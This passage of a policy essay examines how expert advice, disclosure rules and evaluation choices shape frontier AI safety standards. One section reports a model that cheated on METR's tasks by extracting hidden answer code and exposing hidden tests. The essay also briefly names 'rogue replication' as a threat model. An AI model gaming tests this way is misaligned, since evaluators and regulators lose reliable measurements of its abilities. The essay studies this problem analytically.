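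If the regulator uses the lower of the two figures, neither expert can push the threshold up alone. They can still push it up together, because the expert who speaks second hears any exaggeration by the first and prefers repeating it to correcting it. Sealed reports would stop the second expert from copying the first, but the two companies could still agree beforehand to add 0.05. In the negotiations over frontier AI, a government may therefore learn little more from five developers' scientists who endorse the same figure than from one of them.

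Negotiators learn more when their experts want opposite things. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting both experts is then always better than consulting one, provided that they are not both extreme. Two experts who would each reveal nothing alone can together reveal the exact truth over part of the range. The benefit disappears if an extreme expert speaks last. The finding that opposed interests help fits the record of the ozone treaty's technology panel, where makers and users of substitute chemicals had reason to challenge one another.

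A standard also contains several decisions, and experts rarely have a stake in all of them. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that experts may disclose everything they know when there are several questions to decide, even if they would not when there is only one. Suppose a regulator must set a cyber threshold and a deadline for reporting incidents. The developer cares only about the threshold, which it wants loose, and a security agency cares only about the deadline, which it wants short. The regulator can ask the developer about the deadline and the agency about the threshold, and neither gains by lying.

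Battaglini assumes that experts know everything, but in practice the agency may not know the right threshold. The method also needs questions that do not constrain one another, because later work cited by Wolitzky found that full disclosure fails when only some combinations of answers are possible. The developer might then distort its answer about the deadline to keep a looser threshold available.

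Claims that one option is better than another may be easier to believe than claims that an option is good. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who always wants to make a sale, so the buyer should ignore any general praise. If the seller says only which product is better, the buyer can believe it, and the chance of a sale rises from one-half to two-thirds. Similarly, a developer that always wants to release its model might honestly rank two safeguards, even though nobody should trust its claim that both are adequate. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one product will tend to recommend it.

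### Why silence should count against a developer

These models assume that the expert can say anything without penalty. That assumption doesn't hold for test results that a regulator can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which people may withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under those rules, withholding information can fail to conceal it.

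In a hypothetical example, five developers have models that succeed in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of runs on a cyber test. The regulator knows that each has a result and that each wants to look safe. If they all keep quiet, the regulator assumes the average, 6%, for every model. The developers at 2% and 4% therefore publish. The average among the remaining three is now 8%, so the developer at 6% publishes too, followed by the one at 8%. Only the developer at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator can infer its result from its silence. The regulator doesn't need the power to compel disclosure, but it must treat silence as a sign of a bad result and act on it.

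The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why this often fails. If outsiders don't know whether a company has the information, the company may be silent simply because it has nothing to report. Suppose that success rates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 10%, and that each developer has run the test with a probability of one-half. The regulator can't tell silent developers with bad results from those that never ran the test, so it has to judge them all by their average. In equilibrium that average is a success rate of about 5.9%. Developers with worse results, about 41% of those that ran the test, therefore keep quiet, and the regulator treats a model at 9% as if it were at 5.9%.

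If the regulator knows that 90% of developers ran the test, the rate it assumes for a silent developer rises to about 7.6%, and only 24% of developers with results hide them. Requiring companies to announce a test before running it could therefore achieve much of what requiring them to publish the result would. But announcements would not help a government that cannot or will not act when a developer stays silent. Under a voluntary standard, a developer may prefer being suspected of a bad result to publishing it.

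### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking offers some of the best field evidence on what happens when a firm's own measurements help determine its regulatory burden. Banks must fund part of their lending with owners' capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models to help set how much capital each loan required, once the supervisor had approved the models. A lower estimated chance of default meant less capital, which made the loan cheaper for the bank to hold.

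Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied this change in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules over the same period. An early version of the paper found that the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so a group of loans with an estimated rate of 1% would have a true rate of 1.5% to 2%. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the old rules, even though banks had to hold less capital against them.

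A financial crisis began soon after the change, so even models built in good faith might have missed the rise in defaults, but two other findings make that explanation less convincing. The banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk. The underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

The supervisor came closer to delegating the decision than to taking advice. It approved the models and then used their estimates to set the requirement, much as a government does when it uses a developer's own tests to decide whether safeguards apply. Researchers could eventually compare the estimates with outcomes, because bank loans either default or not within a few years. But if a developer understates the chance of a major cyberattack, researchers may never be able to make that comparison, because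 such attacks are rare and their causes are hard to trace.

### Too much to read

Disclosure rules can create the opposite problem. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that American law encourages people to overwhelm regulators with information. An agency must consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule. A party that may later sue has every reason to put each objection on record in detail, and nothing in the procedure requires it to be brief. Wagner calls this "filter failure". She uses "information capture" to mean the control a party can gain over a rule through the volume and complexity of its submissions.

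Long documents mainly burden those with the least time, such as a volunteer who can spare five hours a week for standards. At 20 pages an hour, a 600-page safety report takes 30 hours to read. A company's paid representative can finish it within a week, but the volunteer needs six weeks and may miss the vote, with much the same result as if someone had hidden the information.

Wagner's explanation does not require bad faith, since lawyers who submit everything may only be protecting their clients. Overload is therefore hard to police, because a long submission might be an attempt to bury the 8% or a sincere effort to be complete. The lesson about silence also becomes harder to apply, because a regulator that penalises every omission will receive more pages. Someone will then have to select and summarise what the minister reads, and that person becomes another filter.

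### Gaps that nobody planned

Evaluators also have good reasons to withhold some information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by members of the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends openness by default but lists material that should stay private: test questions about weapons, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and enough of each test set to keep developers from training on the answers. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. This is sensible, but it means that a negotiator from a campaign group may have to accept a finding without being able to check it, while a government official in the same negotiation can. It also gives developers another respectable reason not to disclose bad results.

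Other omissions have less justification. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they covered various topics. The scores measured only the reporting, not the quality of the tests. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had. Access matters because an evaluator who has a week with a model and cannot switch off its safeguards may miss abilities a determined attacker would find.

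The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the evaluators got the job and who paid them. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research (another organisation that tests AI models) and government institutes, and all seven scored zero for integrity. Their overall average was just under 1, compared with about 0.8 for the developers' reports. Independent evaluators were somewhat more forthcoming overall, but they too left out facts that readers need to judge their independence. A government institute may have thought its funding too obvious to mention.

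*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, gathered about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the results came from only one party. The audit also compared 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5%.

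Neither figure proves that anyone meant to mislead. Much of the data comes from public leaderboards that outsiders run, so a result with only one source did not necessarily come from the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on AI agent benchmarks and 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. Most results probably have a single source because nobody had the time or money to repeat the test.

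The disagreements also have innocent explanations. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores chance variation. If two evaluators each ask a model 100 questions, and it has an 83% chance of answering each correctly, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. Differences in settings and instructions add further variation. The rate of disagreement also depends heavily on what one counts. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% diverged by more than the threshold.

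Missing details make it hard to tell these explanations from selective reporting. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of those settings and the developers supplied none. Reuel and colleagues note that an evaluator may omit such details "by choice or because the information was not captured".

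None of the benchmark records linked to a preregistered plan, so when a result is missing, readers usually cannot tell whether nobody ran the test or someone withheld the result because they disliked it. Every agent result also lacked both an evaluation plan and the limits on each run. A negotiator who hears that a model succeeded in 4% of runs on such a test may be unable to find out how long the model had to try.

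## How technical choices carry assumptions into a standard

Suppose the negotiator learns that the model had one hour per run. She may not realise that the evaluator chose that limit, or that with three hours the model would have succeeded in 9% of runs instead of 4%. If the standard requires safeguards only above 5%, the model is exempt because of the one-hour limit, and the standard depends on the assumption that attackers give up after an hour. This is an imported assumption, a premise that enters a standard through a technical choice and that nobody put to the parties for decision.

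Importing an assumption differs from filtering, in which information fails to reach the people who decide. The evaluator may have written "one hour" on the first page of her report. It also differs from bias, a preference for one outcome. She may not care whether the model passes, and may have used an hour because her laboratory always does. Candid and disinterested experts can import assumptions, so rules against secrecy and conflicts of interest will not prevent it.

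### Varying the choice

The parties can find many of these assumptions by varying a technical choice within the range that competent experts would accept and checking whether the outcome under the standard changes. If time limits of one hour and three hours are both defensible, and the model is exempt under one but not the other, the parties should decide the limit. If the longer limit only raises the model's score from 1% to 2%, and the outcome stays the same, they can leave the limit to the evaluator.

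The invented cyber clause, with its limit of 5% of runs, contains several such choices, including the threat model. A lone beginner might try an attack once, while a well-resourced group could run the model 50 times and need only one success. The clause exempts a model that succeeds in 3% of runs, but if the runs are independent, that model has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. A limit of 5% per run therefore makes sense only for attackers who can't make many attempts, or who risk discovery each time they fail.

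Naming the threat model makes clear what a risk assessment covers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it called the model a low-risk improvement for two threats: the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside human control. Repeating "low-risk" without naming them extends METR's conclusion to threats it wasn't assessing.

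Another choice is how hard the evaluator works to draw out the model's abilities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) counts the model's tools and its budget of text or queries among the background conditions of a test. These conditions can change the score substantially. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 25% with the usual budget and 29% with ten times as much. Over 32 runs, it solved 46% of the problems at least once. A reader's comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complains of a wider gap between the 32% OpenAI reported for a model and the 11% Epoch reported.

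The 78% above also assumes that the attacker's 50 attempts are independent. If GPT-5 had had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem in each run, it would have solved nearly all of them within 32 runs. It solved only 46% and failed the rest every time. An attacker's 50 attempts might likewise all fail together.

The rule for scoring a run as a success also depends on the attacker the drafters have in mind. If a model completes five of the six stages of an attack and then stops, a professional could finish the attack, but a beginner may be unable to.

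A clause could also be based on how much the model helps people instead of what it does alone, which would require a baseline. If volunteers succeed in 4% of attempts without AI, 8% with an older public model and 9% with the new one, the new model adds five percentage points over no AI or one over the older model. If each release is compared with the one before it, every release could add one point and none would cross a five-point limit. OpenAI avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline, though it could have chosen another year.

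Finally, the clause has to specify who bears the burden of proof. Its stricter margin for error, which exempts a model only when the evaluator is 95% confident that it qualifies, puts that burden on the developer. People can accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the model should be exempt.

### One model, three time horizons

An evaluation in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in terms of how long its tasks take people. METR gives the model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. The model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

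p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one-half, so h is the "50% time horizon". A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

METR (2026) had difficulty applying this measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

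METR published results for three ways of treating these attempts. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical standard that requires safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Safeguards required above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
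| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure equals nearly seven working weeks. Every row uses the same model and the same test runs. If METR had followed its usual rule and published only 11.3 hours, it would have been honest and consistent, but the standard would have exempted Sol without anyone deciding that cheating should count as failure.

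There are reasons to count cheating as a failure, to count it as a pass, and to discard the attempts. A customer who orders working software gets nothing useful from a model that passes the tests by cheating, which supports counting it as a failure. But a cyber standard is meant to detect much the same skill, finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, so a successful exploit there looks more like a pass. Discarding the attempts avoids having to choose, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating depends partly on the evaluator.

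Assigning the burden of proof could decide the verdict even if the scoring rule remained unsettled. If OpenAI had to show that Sol's horizon was below 24 hours, it would fail under every treatment, because both published intervals extend above 24 hours and the remaining estimate is far higher. A regulator that had to show the horizon was above 24 hours would fail under the first two treatments, because those intervals also extend below 24. A minister may struggle to choose between ways of scoring an exploit, but can decide which side must prove its case when the evidence is this poor.

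METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That was a reasonable judgement about one model, but using the same reasoning as a general rule would mean assuming that new models stay close to the trend, and safety standards are partly meant to catch models that don't.

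How to treat cheating is only one of the choices behind a time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) varied several others, focusing on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose standard result was 11 hours 59 minutes. Using only the tasks METR had never made public lowered this to 7 hours 11 minutes. Whether that difference matters depends on a standard's threshold. A 24-hour threshold would exempt the model either way, but an 8-hour threshold would exempt it only if the estimate used the private tasks alone.

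Strangely, doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's measured time horizon. When the researcher credited Opus 4.6 with success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it extends further into the long tasks. If a standard required safeguards above a ten-hour horizon, a developer could in principle avoid them by making its model more reliable on easy tasks.

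The 50% success rate is also a choice. METR reports an 80% horizon too, which the same curve gives as h(1/4)^(1/β), and its figures imply a value of only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The appropriate success rate depends on the harm. A company that wants to replace an engineer may need 80%, while an attacker who can easily retry may accept far less than 50%.

The human completion times used to calculate the horizon are also uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports measured times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other times are estimates, and METR's later analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours is an extrapolation. METR found that reasonable variations mostly stay within its confidence intervals. It states the uncertainty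 openly, but a standard that uses only the central estimate would leave it out.

### A fault that every user inherits

The same METR analysis describes a mistake in the curve-fitting. An unnecessary term had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, and removing it lowered them by up to 20%, so anyone who had used the earlier figures had relied on overestimates.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions in Epoch AI's benchmark, FrontierMath, and Epoch initially estimated that 7% of them contained errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

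By then others had used the original version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* compared that model with its rivals on it, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) used it to chart progress. Epoch AI had itself reported results on it in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Having several organisations repeat the test would help with the gaps in public test results, but it would not have exposed this fault, because they would all have marked the answers against the same faulty key.

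According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models' rankings stayed similar on the corrected version of FrontierMath, but all their scores rose. This matters because standards usually depend on scores. The correction would have left a rule for the three best models largely unaffected, but it could have changed which models were covered by a rule for those scoring above 50%. In OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems. After the correction, it scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

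The correction can explain at most part of that rise. OpenAI's figure matches 17 correct answers on the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. The correction could have raised the score to no more than 29 of the 41 remaining private problems, or about 71%. That assumes GPT-5.5 first failed and then solved all 12 problems that Epoch corrected, and never solved any that Epoch removed. Different test settings or chance probably account for the rest. Even so, the correction alone could have raised the model's score past a 50% threshold.

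The episode also shows that varying a technical choice works as a test only if the range that experts accept includes the true value. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems in the lower tiers, however often they tried. It allowed for errors in another 10%, which it considered conservative, and concluded that the remaining 20% were likely to be out of reach. Varying the error rate from the 2% that Epoch then knew about to the 10% it allowed for would have put between 20% and 28% out of reach. The later audit found errors in about 43% of the problems in those tiers, more than enough to account for every problem that Epoch thought the models could not solve.

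The errors in FrontierMath lowered scores for OpenAI's models along with everyone else's. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of its problems, but a simpler explanation than bias is that the mathematicians and Epoch trusted their checking too much.

### How assumptions spread without pressure

People who work in one field tend to accept the same range of choices, which makes their shared assumptions hard to see. The legal scholar James Kwak described a related problem, "cultural capture", in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). When a regulator comes to favour the industry it oversees, the usual explanations are money, political pressure and the prospect of a job. Kwak argued that regulators can also absorb an industry's outlook without any of these, because they are more receptive to people they see as part of their own group, consider higher in status, or know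 socially.

Assumptions can enter frontier AI standards unnoticed because the experts involved often share a background. Government evaluators and developers' scientists often trained in the same departments, and many of AISI's staff came from the companies whose models they now test. If everyone in a meeting learned to compare models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, the 50% threshold can enter a standard without anyone lobbying for it or questioning it. A bank's fraud investigator might ask why an attack that works one time in ten doesn't count.

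Cultural capture is hard to prove, since a regulator who agrees with an industry may have heard a good argument. Drafters can partly check for it by asking outsiders with relevant knowledge, such as insurers or penetration testers, what choices they would make. If the outsiders accept the same choices as the insiders, shared culture is a less likely explanation. If they would choose differently and that changes the verdict, the drafters have reason to discuss the choice, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

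Numbers also carry prestige. A researcher on METR's original study of time horizons warned in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. METR (2026) corrects the common misreading that a time horizon is how long an AI system can work independently. It refers to how long a human would take to do the same work. A drafter who misses the distinction could set a 24-hour limit on time horizons, believing that it restricts how long a system runs unattended.

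In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2026), Abdu and Jacobs argue that evaluations are replacing standards altogether. In other industries, people first agree on what a product must do and then use evaluations to check whether it does. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs argue, the evaluation comes first and is then treated as the agreement. Its design contains "hidden governance decisions", including whose safety matters and which capabilities are important. Authority then moves from specialists in fields such as consumer protection, civil rights and privacy to AI experts.

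The invented clause could easily have come about because a laboratory had the staff to build a cyber test, the test produced a percentage, and drafters looking for something to regulate adopted that percentage. A harm without a test gets a vaguer sentence or none. Carro and colleagues warn of a related confusion between the criterion, which is the quality people care about, and the metric used to measure it. In the clause, the criterion is whether a model would help someone carry out a serious attack, and the metric is the model's success rate on a list of tasks.

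Abdu and Jacobs rely mainly on the language that companies and governments use. They quote Dario Amodei telling the US Senate that AI testing is in its infancy compared with aircraft testing, and they read his remark as an argument for delaying regulation. The remark may also have been accurate, as the errors in FrontierMath suggest. Their article is persuasive on how evaluations gain authority, but it does not show that this weakened any particular standard. Abdu and Jacobs do not recommend abandoning evaluations, but they want meaningful standards to come first, with procedures that represent the public interest in the design of both.

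### What experts should disclose

Experts can fairly reply that every standard needs some assumptions, and that removing the numbers does not remove them. If a law required safeguards for models that pose an "unreasonable" cyber risk, an official would still have to imagine an attacker, a number of attempts and a basis for comparison, and might never write them down. Technical assumptions can be tested in a way that an official's intuition cannot. METR, for example, could calculate Sol's horizon in three ways, and Epoch could find and correct its own errors.

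The reply is right about the alternative, but it depends on conditions that often aren't met. An outsider can test an assumption only if the evaluator records it, and most public test results lack at least one setting that a second evaluator would need. Someone must also have the time, the money and a reason to check. FrontierMath had been in use for well over a year before the audit found how many of its problems were faulty.

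Barnett and Thiergart argued in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulation based on AI evaluations needs explicit assumptions. A full list of assumptions would recreate the overload that Wagner describes. Evaluators could more usefully report the choices that change the verdict, along with the result under each acceptable alternative. A table with three rows was enough for Sol and the 24-hour limit. An evaluator can usually publish such a table without revealing secret test questions.

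Some variations require only a new calculation. METR's three figures for Sol come from one set of runs, and drafters could also change the baseline or the burden of proof without running the model again. Giving the model three hours instead of one requires new runs, so the drafters would have to decide which variations of this kind are worth paying for.

Developers could also abuse the procedure. A company with an unwelcome result can nearly always find another defensible way to analyse it, and could keep asking for variations until one exempts its model. The drafters can prevent this by fixing the list of variations before the test begins, but they would still need a way to deal with unanticipated mistakes. When a clause relies on a benchmark, they should name the version and state whether a correction changes the threshold, reopens past verdicts or applies only to later models.

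## Whether facts can be separated from values

Even after drafters have specified the test, the tools and the version of the benchmark, someone has to decide whether the results are strong enough to act on. One appealing division of labour would have experts report what the model can do and elected governments decide how much danger to accept. Philosophers call the principle behind it the value-free ideal, which Dressel's *Inductive risk* describes as the view that scientists "should, as much as possible, avoid significant non-epistemic value-judgments" when they make scientific choices. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or commercial, unlike values such as accuracy, which help people find the truth.

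The ideal of separating facts from values has a democratic purpose. If evaluators let their own view of acceptable risk shape a result, they make a decision that voters gave to someone else, possibly without anyone noticing. The ideal also helps in negotiations, because a government and a developer who disagree about risk can both rely on a finding only if it doesn't already contain one side's view.

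### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
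4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A manufacturer needs much more evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

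The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this problem inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. For an AI standard, the two possible mistakes are a false alarm, which imposes safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, and a miss, which exempts a model that needs them.

### How many runs are enough

The invented cyber clause shows how early the judgement comes in. In its stricter version, a model escapes safeguards only if the evaluator is 95% confident that its true success rate is below 5%. Suppose she runs the test ten times and the model fails every time. If the runs are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

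p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes every run, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26% for ten runs and about 4.9% for 60. Even a perfect record over ten runs therefore can't exempt the model, so an evaluator with a budget for ten runs has decided before testing that every model needs safeguards.

The same small budget helps the developer if the burden of proof is reversed and the regulator has to show, with the same confidence, that the true rate is above 5%. The regulator would need at least three successes in ten runs, and a model with a true rate of 8% would produce that many only about 4% of the time.

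Longer tests mainly protect developers whose models are safe. The table uses the stricter version of the clause.

| Runs | Most successes that still exempt the model | Chance of exemption at a true rate of 1% | Chance of exemption at a true rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exemption impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 0 | 55% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 0.03% |

With 60 runs, a developer whose model has a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of having to apply safeguards that the drafters did not intend for it. With 200 runs, that chance falls to 5%, but someone has to pay for the extra 140. The 95% confidence level is also a choice. Exempting the model would take 45 runs without a success at 90% confidence and 90 at 99%. The usual levels rest on custom and have no rigid theoretical basis, according to a statistics textbook that Rudner quoted.

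Toxicologists face the same problem, with more expensive tests. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A two-year study with 200 rats, 50 at each of three doses and 50 given none, cost roughly $3 million. A dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in 100 would probably go undetected, since there is a 60% chance that a group of 50 would contain no extra case. If regulators then treat that dose as safe, their decision depends partly on how many rats the study's budget allowed.

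### What each mistake costs

The third premise, that the evidence required depends on the cost of error, has a simple mathematical form. Let p now be the probability that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. Requiring them wastes the cost of a false alarm if the model is safe, an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Waiting risks the cost of a miss, an expected loss of p × C_miss. Requiring safeguards is the better choice when

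p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

Suppose a ministry thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. It will then want safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/20, or 5%. (This 5% is unrelated to the clause's 5% of runs.) A developer that considers the two mistakes equally bad will want safeguards only when the probability is above 50%. If both accept that the probability is 12%, the ministry will require safeguards and the developer will oppose them, though neither has misread the evidence. Further tests could change the 12% estimate, but the two will keep disagreeing unless it falls below 5% or rises above 50%.

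The parties can also agree on whether to require safeguards without agreeing on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a probability of 12%, the formula calls for safeguards if a miss is more than about 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Two parties who put the ratio at 10 and 1,000 would therefore both require them.

Costs are partly a factual matter, since economists can estimate what a month's delay costs a company or what a past cyberattack cost a hospital. The harder disagreement is over how to compare losses that fall on different people. The developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, while people outside the company bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Testing can't settle how much weight each group deserves.

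### Reporting a probability and stopping there

The calculation seems to let experts stay out of the dispute by supplying the 12% and leaving others to apply the costs. Jeffrey (1956) proposed this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, a reply to Rudner. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, but concluded that scientists should therefore state how probable each hypothesis is instead of accepting or rejecting it.

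Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child, and a vet to a pet monkey. The evidence that it is safe might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. Simply declaring the batch safe or unsafe would therefore fail one of them, but a scientist can serve both by reporting the probability that it is safe.

His argument applies well to AI standards, because drafters can attach different consequences to the same test. An unnecessary confidential report to the government does a developer little harm, while an unnecessary halt to training does a great deal. A 12% probability of danger might therefore justify the report but not the halt. An evaluator who announces that a model "is dangerous" hides this difference in what the evidence can justify, whatever she thinks about the harms.

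Rudner had anticipated this defence. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 12%, and so has again had to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. He admitted that his view had serious, possibly fatal, difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, it would be hard to follow in practice, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability.

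The lack of such a theory matters even in a small example. Suppose a model's true success rate is either 2% or 8%, and it succeeds twice in 60 runs. That result is about 2.4 times as likely if the true rate is 2% as if it is 8%. An evaluator who initially gave the 8% rate a 25% chance should now give it 12%. A colleague who started at 50% should now give it 29%. They saw the same runs and made no mistakes, but they would give the minister different probabilities.

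### Hedging, and what it leaves undecided

Gregor Betz, a philosopher who defended the value-free ideal in 2013, thinks experts can avoid this trouble because they don't have to give a single probability. They can report a range, show the result under several models, or state it conditionally, as in "if you start from 25%, the answer is 12%". If even that is too uncertain, they can weaken the claim until it is as secure as the facts that governments already take for granted, such as the toxicity of plutonium. Betz pointed to guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. Authors give a full probability distribution only in the best state, and in the worst they may say only that scientists understand the process poorly.

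In the example, the evaluator would report both 12% and 29%. Under either figure, the ministry would require safeguards because its threshold is 5%, and the developer would oppose them because its threshold is 50%. Only a party with a threshold between 12% and 29%, such as one that thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, would need to know which starting estimate is better. By reporting both figures, the evaluator shows who should care about the remaining uncertainty without taking a side.

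Critics reply that hedging only moves the value judgement elsewhere. In a 2009 book, Douglas argued that even a statement of uncertainty may be wrong, and that a scientist who considers it accurate enough has made a moral judgement about the consequences of error. Betz's answer was to hedge further, which works logically because a sufficiently weak claim carries almost no risk of error. A claim that a model's true rate lies between 0% and 26% may be very secure, but a drafter still can't tell from it whether the model needs safeguards, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

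Experts must also choose which uncertainties to report. A test with five debatable choices and three defensible options for each can be run in 243 ways. The evaluator can limit her report to the combinations that change the verdict, but only if the drafters have already told her where the thresholds are. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument but maintains that science advisers still have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons. That seems right about advisers who have ten minutes with a minister, even if an evaluator with unlimited pages could avoid most such judgements.

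The decision to stop testing is harder to hedge, because the evaluator can't report what further runs would have shown. Suppose an evaluator applies the stricter clause after 60, 100 and 200 runs and stops as soon as the model qualifies. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% then has about an 8% chance of exemption, although no single check would exempt it more than 5% of the time. Drafters can correct for this by fixing the schedule in advance, but someone still has to decide that a further 1,000 runs aren't worth the delay.

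### Which claims about values survive

People who say that science is full of values may mean that values motivate research, that values set thresholds, or that values enter the findings. These claims need different evidence, and a negotiator who confuses them may dismiss a sound result because she dislikes the organisation that paid for it.

Values motivate research, but this does little to undermine the ideal of separating facts from values. Governments pay for cyber tests because they fear cyberattacks, yet a model may succeed in 8% of runs whoever ordered the test. Rudner thought the argument from motivation was too weak to rely on, because defenders of the ideal could reply that the choice of a problem comes before the scientific work begins.

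The claim that values set thresholds withstands every objection considered so far. Jeffrey and Betz deny that the scientist has to weigh a false alarm against a miss, but they don't deny that someone has to. Their position is therefore compatible with a standard in which a parliament chooses the burden of proof and the acceptable error rates, and evaluators then work out how many runs those choices require.

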